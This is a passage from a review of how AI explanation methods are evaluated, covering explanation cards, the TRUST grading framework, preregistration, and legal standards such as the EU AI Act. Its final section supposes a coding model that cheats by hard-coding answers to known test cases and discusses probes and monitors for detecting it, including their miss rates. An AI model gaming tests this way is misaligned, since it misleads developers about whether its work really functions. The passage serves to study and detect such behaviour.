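Only the last test needs new work from doctors, so Lago and colleagues would save it for methods that pass the others. They tried the first three on two heatmap methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy remained stable.

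Testing plausibility before fidelity can screen out faithful heatmaps. If a model recognises sick patients from information in the background of a scan, a faithful heatmap will highlight the background and get a low plausibility score. Lago and colleagues give almost this example, yet their procedure could reject the heatmap before any doctor saw it. Boggust and colleagues advise comparing heatmaps with human expectations only when researchers already know that the model relies on the expected features. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, so developers would have to choose and justify their own.

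A card for a whole method doesn't show whether a particular explanation is reliable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a card for each explanation. One of its examples is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account, and the explanation is that $14,000 would have been enough. She may assume that $16,000 would also be enough, or that the advice will still hold after two years of saving, when she is two years older. Either assumption could be wrong if the model is complicated.

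Günther and colleagues call the suggested change stable if the model approves everyone in some region around it. In symbols, there must be lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* for the features such that

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{whenever} \quad l < x < u$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's score for an applicant *x* and *t* is the score needed for approval. They define a similar region around the applicant's current details, and prove that a counterfactual with neither region gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit records, recommends saving 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger sum also works, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job could change the decision.

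Their other card is for a doctor reading SHAP scores for a heart disease prediction. In one example, the scores for age rise with age, but making one patient older lowers the prediction. This can happen because changing age also changes the scores of other features. If ten more years raise the score for age by 0.2 and lower the score for exercise-induced chest pain by 0.5, the prediction falls by 0.3. To make the card, the provider takes a group of similar patients, varies each one's age, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these two lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP plot to judge the effect of age.

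Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent mistakes. The loan card has a reasonable chance of preventing them because it uses ordinary language. The SHAP card adds two lines to a plot that people already find difficult. In the 2020 survey, hardly any data scientists could say what the scores on such plots meant.

### The TRUST framework

Cards record the evidence for a method, but someone still has to judge how strong it is. Sanchez and Yu propose grading methods in five tiers, which they call TRUST, and provide a card as an online form for recording the evaluation. The first tier contains the basic requirements described earlier, including faithfulness and usefulness for a particular task. The others ask for progressively stronger evidence:

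- Tier 2 is review by independent experts, in a format they already know. Since they can't read everything, the sample should concentrate on important cases, such as those near the model's decision boundary.
- Tier 3 is stable meaning. Small changes to the input shouldn't change the explanation, and people from different fields should understand its terms the same way. "Bias" means a systematic error to a statistician but may mean discrimination to a regulator.
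- Tier 4 is success in other settings, with tests on dozens of tasks, including some where researchers know the right answer.
- Tier 5 is a new prediction. Someone uses the explanation to decide what to test in the real world, and the test confirms it.

Their main example is the iterative random forest (iRF), which biologists use to find factors that act together. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. iRF trains one forest, then trains another that gives more weight to the features that proved important. It treats features on the same path through a tree as a possible interaction. It then repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the interactions that appear consistently.

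One team used a version of iRF to study hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, and searched more than a billion candidate interactions. Heart biologists reviewed the results blind, mixed with negative controls. Some controls were interactions that iRF had ranked in the middle, and others were chosen at random. The controls matter because an expert can often think of a reason why two genes might interact. If the biologists had found the random pairs just as convincing, their approval of the real results would have meant little. Sanchez and Yu don't report how the ratings compared, so the review is a good example of the procedure but provides little evidence for iRF.

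Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five genes and interactions the team proposed. This is strong evidence for those four, but with only five tests, the method's true success rate could be from about 28% to 99%. In a study of fruit flies, previously published experiments supported 16 of 20 interactions. This shows that iRF can recover known biology, which is less than the fifth tier requires.

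Sanchez and Yu also graded three methods that involve language models.

| Method | Tiers with robust evidence | Tiers with partial evidence | Tiers not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iRF | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | None |
| CD-T | None | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| SPEX | None | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| GCT | 5 | 1 to 4 | None |

CD-T finds a circuit of attention heads and the words those heads attend to most. Researchers applied it to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and urologists found that those words were relevant to the diagnosis. But a circuit describes how information moves through the model, and it is unclear whether urologists can reliably translate this into medical reasons. No one has used the results to improve the model or make it safer.

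SPEX masks parts of a prompt to find combinations of words that affect the answer. On questions that require facts from several documents, its developers compared these combinations with supporting facts marked by human annotators. Because the annotators had marked words without grouping them, the comparison couldn't confirm that SPEX had found the right combinations.

GCT gets a top grade in the fifth tier, but it explains the brain more than the language model. It uses a language model's representations to predict activity in a brain region and proposes a concept that the region responds to. A language model then writes stories about the concept, and researchers scan people's brains to see whether the stories activate the region. The success rates varied and were generally lower than iRF's 80%. GCT has only partial support in the four lower tiers, so a method can get a top grade in a higher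 tier without full support in the lower ones. The two methods that explain a language model's own output, CD-T and SPEX, are not robust in any tier.

Yu helped to develop all four methods, and the development of iRF inspired the framework. iRF's high grades therefore illustrate TRUST but do not independently test it. The lower grades for the other methods suggest that Sanchez and Yu were not simply promoting Yu's work. But they set no numerical boundary between "partial" and "robust", so other people might grade the same evidence differently. Having several outsiders complete the card for each method would show how much the grades depend on who assigns them.

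### Reporting, preregistration and repetition

A well-graded method can still produce a bad result in a particular study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the following with every claim:

1. The task: the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error.
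2. The error that remains with the explanation they chose.
3. Whether other explanations fit equally well. If so, they should report the whole group and not just one member.
4. The uncertainty, for example across random seeds, datasets and settings.
5. A comparison with explicit null models, such as networks with random weights.
6. The scope of the claim and the alternatives they haven't ruled out.

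The remaining error has a simple definition. If *q* is a question about the model, and μ describes which questions matter and how much, the error of an explanation *e* is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(\text{model}(q),\, e(q))\bigr]$$

Here model(*q*) is the true answer, *e*(*q*) is the answer that follows from the explanation, and *D* is the penalty for a difference between them. Suppose a researcher thinks that an activation at the end of a landmark's name encodes the landmark's city. Each question is what the model will answer after the researcher patches this activation from one landmark to another, and a wrong prediction has a penalty of 1. If the explanation predicts 170 of 200 answers correctly, the remaining error is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. The interval should be wider if the 200 patches reuse a few landmarks, because the results are not independent.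 As a null test, the researcher could shuffle the cities among the landmarks and count how many predictions are still correct.

These steps don't have to take much compute. Researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty, and 20 random comparisons are enough to get a p-value just under 0.05. The steps don't prevent a biased choice of task, as the paper acknowledges. A researcher could drop the landmarks where the patch fails, without saying so, and describe the rest as the task. Declaring the task shows readers which landmarks the result covers, but not that the researcher chose them after seeing where the patch worked.

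Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before running the test, addresses this problem. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings turned out to be false, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it for interpretability too. For the landmark claim, the plan would list the landmarks, the layer, the measure, and the error above which the researcher would abandon the claim. The researcher wouldn't preregister the first sweep over layers and positions, since it is meant to find a hypothesis.

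Preregistration gives weaker protection in interpretability than in a clinical trial. A trial takes months and involves other people, but a researcher can run 200 patching experiments privately in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Having someone else choose the test prompts would be safer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does something similar by keeping part of its test data private.

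Independent repetition can also reveal how much a result depends on one team's choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which different research groups analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. Similarly, in interpretability, Miller and colleagues ran new tests on the name-task circuit, and Haklay and colleagues ran new tests on a "previous-token head". Both checks narrowed the conclusions that the original work could support, though neither proved it wrong. Rerunning the original code would probably have revealed neither problem, because it would have repeated the same choices.

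### Formal standards and legal duties

NIST (2021), the US standards agency, proposed four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, individual users should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also work only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The third principle amounts to faithfulness, so a developer who adopted it would have a reason to test explanations, but the principles are a proposal and create no legal duty to test.

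The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes methods for meeting the needs of different groups, including users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected by a system. It covers a system's whole life and includes a clause on evaluating the system's explanations under "Verification and validation". An annex covers concerns and limitations, which in a March 2025 draft included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and the effect of the reader's expertise. The experiments with data scientists and patients' photographs found similar problems. The specification is voluntary, so it can guide an organisation that wants to validate a tool but doesn't by itself require validation.

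Günther and colleagues discuss two articles on explanations in the European Union's AI Act, both covering systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the provider's instructions must include the information these organisations need to do so.

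Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right. Under a 2026 amendment, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products.

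As Günther and colleagues describe them, the two articles require people to provide information but don't name an explanation method or a test of its faithfulness. A bank might therefore try to comply by providing a SHAP plot that nobody had checked. A regulator could object that a misleading plot doesn't help anyone interpret the output, but that objection would depend on what "transparent" means rather than on a missed test. Günther and colleagues argue that their cards could help with both articles because they include the limits of each explanation, though no court has tested this argument.

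European standards bodies are writing more detailed standards for the Act. Once the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal, developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Following the standards is voluntary, but if they include tests of explanations, developers will have a strong practical reason to run those tests. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and a voluntary code of practice to help their developers comply. Developers' studies of their own models' activations, like the studies in Anthropic's system cards, therefore don't come under Article 13 just because the models are powerful.

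### Matching the evidence to the claim

The same probe result could appear in a research paper, a monitoring system or a release decision, and each use needs different evidence. The table below draws on the research described so far to list the minimum evidence that would make each claim reasonable. No standards body has adopted it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Suitable operator |
|---|---|---|
| The activations encode a property | Accurate predictions on new data, with layout and wording controlled; clearly better results than the same analysis on random networks | A data scientist, with a specialist to choose the controls |
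| The model uses the property | Changing the activations changes the behaviour as predicted on new prompts; unrelated changes of the same size don't | An interpretability specialist |
| A monitor detects a behaviour | Both error rates on data like real traffic, including long and adversarial inputs; an estimate of how common the behaviour is; new tests after every update | Trained reviewers who follow a procedure, with specialists to build and retest the monitor |
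| A model is safe to release | Several kinds of evidence, including behavioural tests; limits set in advance; checks by outsiders on the version to be released | A team from several fields, with independent evaluators |

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by writing programs that only return the expected answers to known test cases. A data scientist trains a probe that separates these from honest programs with 92% accuracy. To claim that the activations encode cheating, they need to test the probe on honest and cheating programs of similar length and style, written for problems it hasn't seen. If the probe then scores 90%, but the same procedure scores 84% on random networks, only the six-point difference supports the claim about what the model has learned.

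A stronger claim is that the model uses this information when it cheats. A specialist could test this by removing the probe's direction from the activations while the model works on new problems. If the model then cheats less but solves ordinary problems as well as before, and removing other directions has no such effect, the claim is reasonable for problems of this kind. If the model cheats just as often, the probe may have found something that is only correlated with cheating, or the model may also represent the information in another way.

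If the developer only wants to catch dishonest programs, it matters less why the probe works. Suppose 1% of programs are dishonest, and the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. About 48% of the programs it flags will then be dishonest. Reviewers can check each flagged program without knowing anything about activations, by running it on new test cases to see whether it works.

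A successful monitor would not make the model safe to release, because one dishonest program in ten would still get through and the model might have other faults that nobody has thought to look for. Before testing, the developer would need to decide how much cheating is acceptable and which other behaviours to examine. Outside evaluators would then need access to the version intended for release, and the freedom to choose their own problems and run their own controls on its activations.
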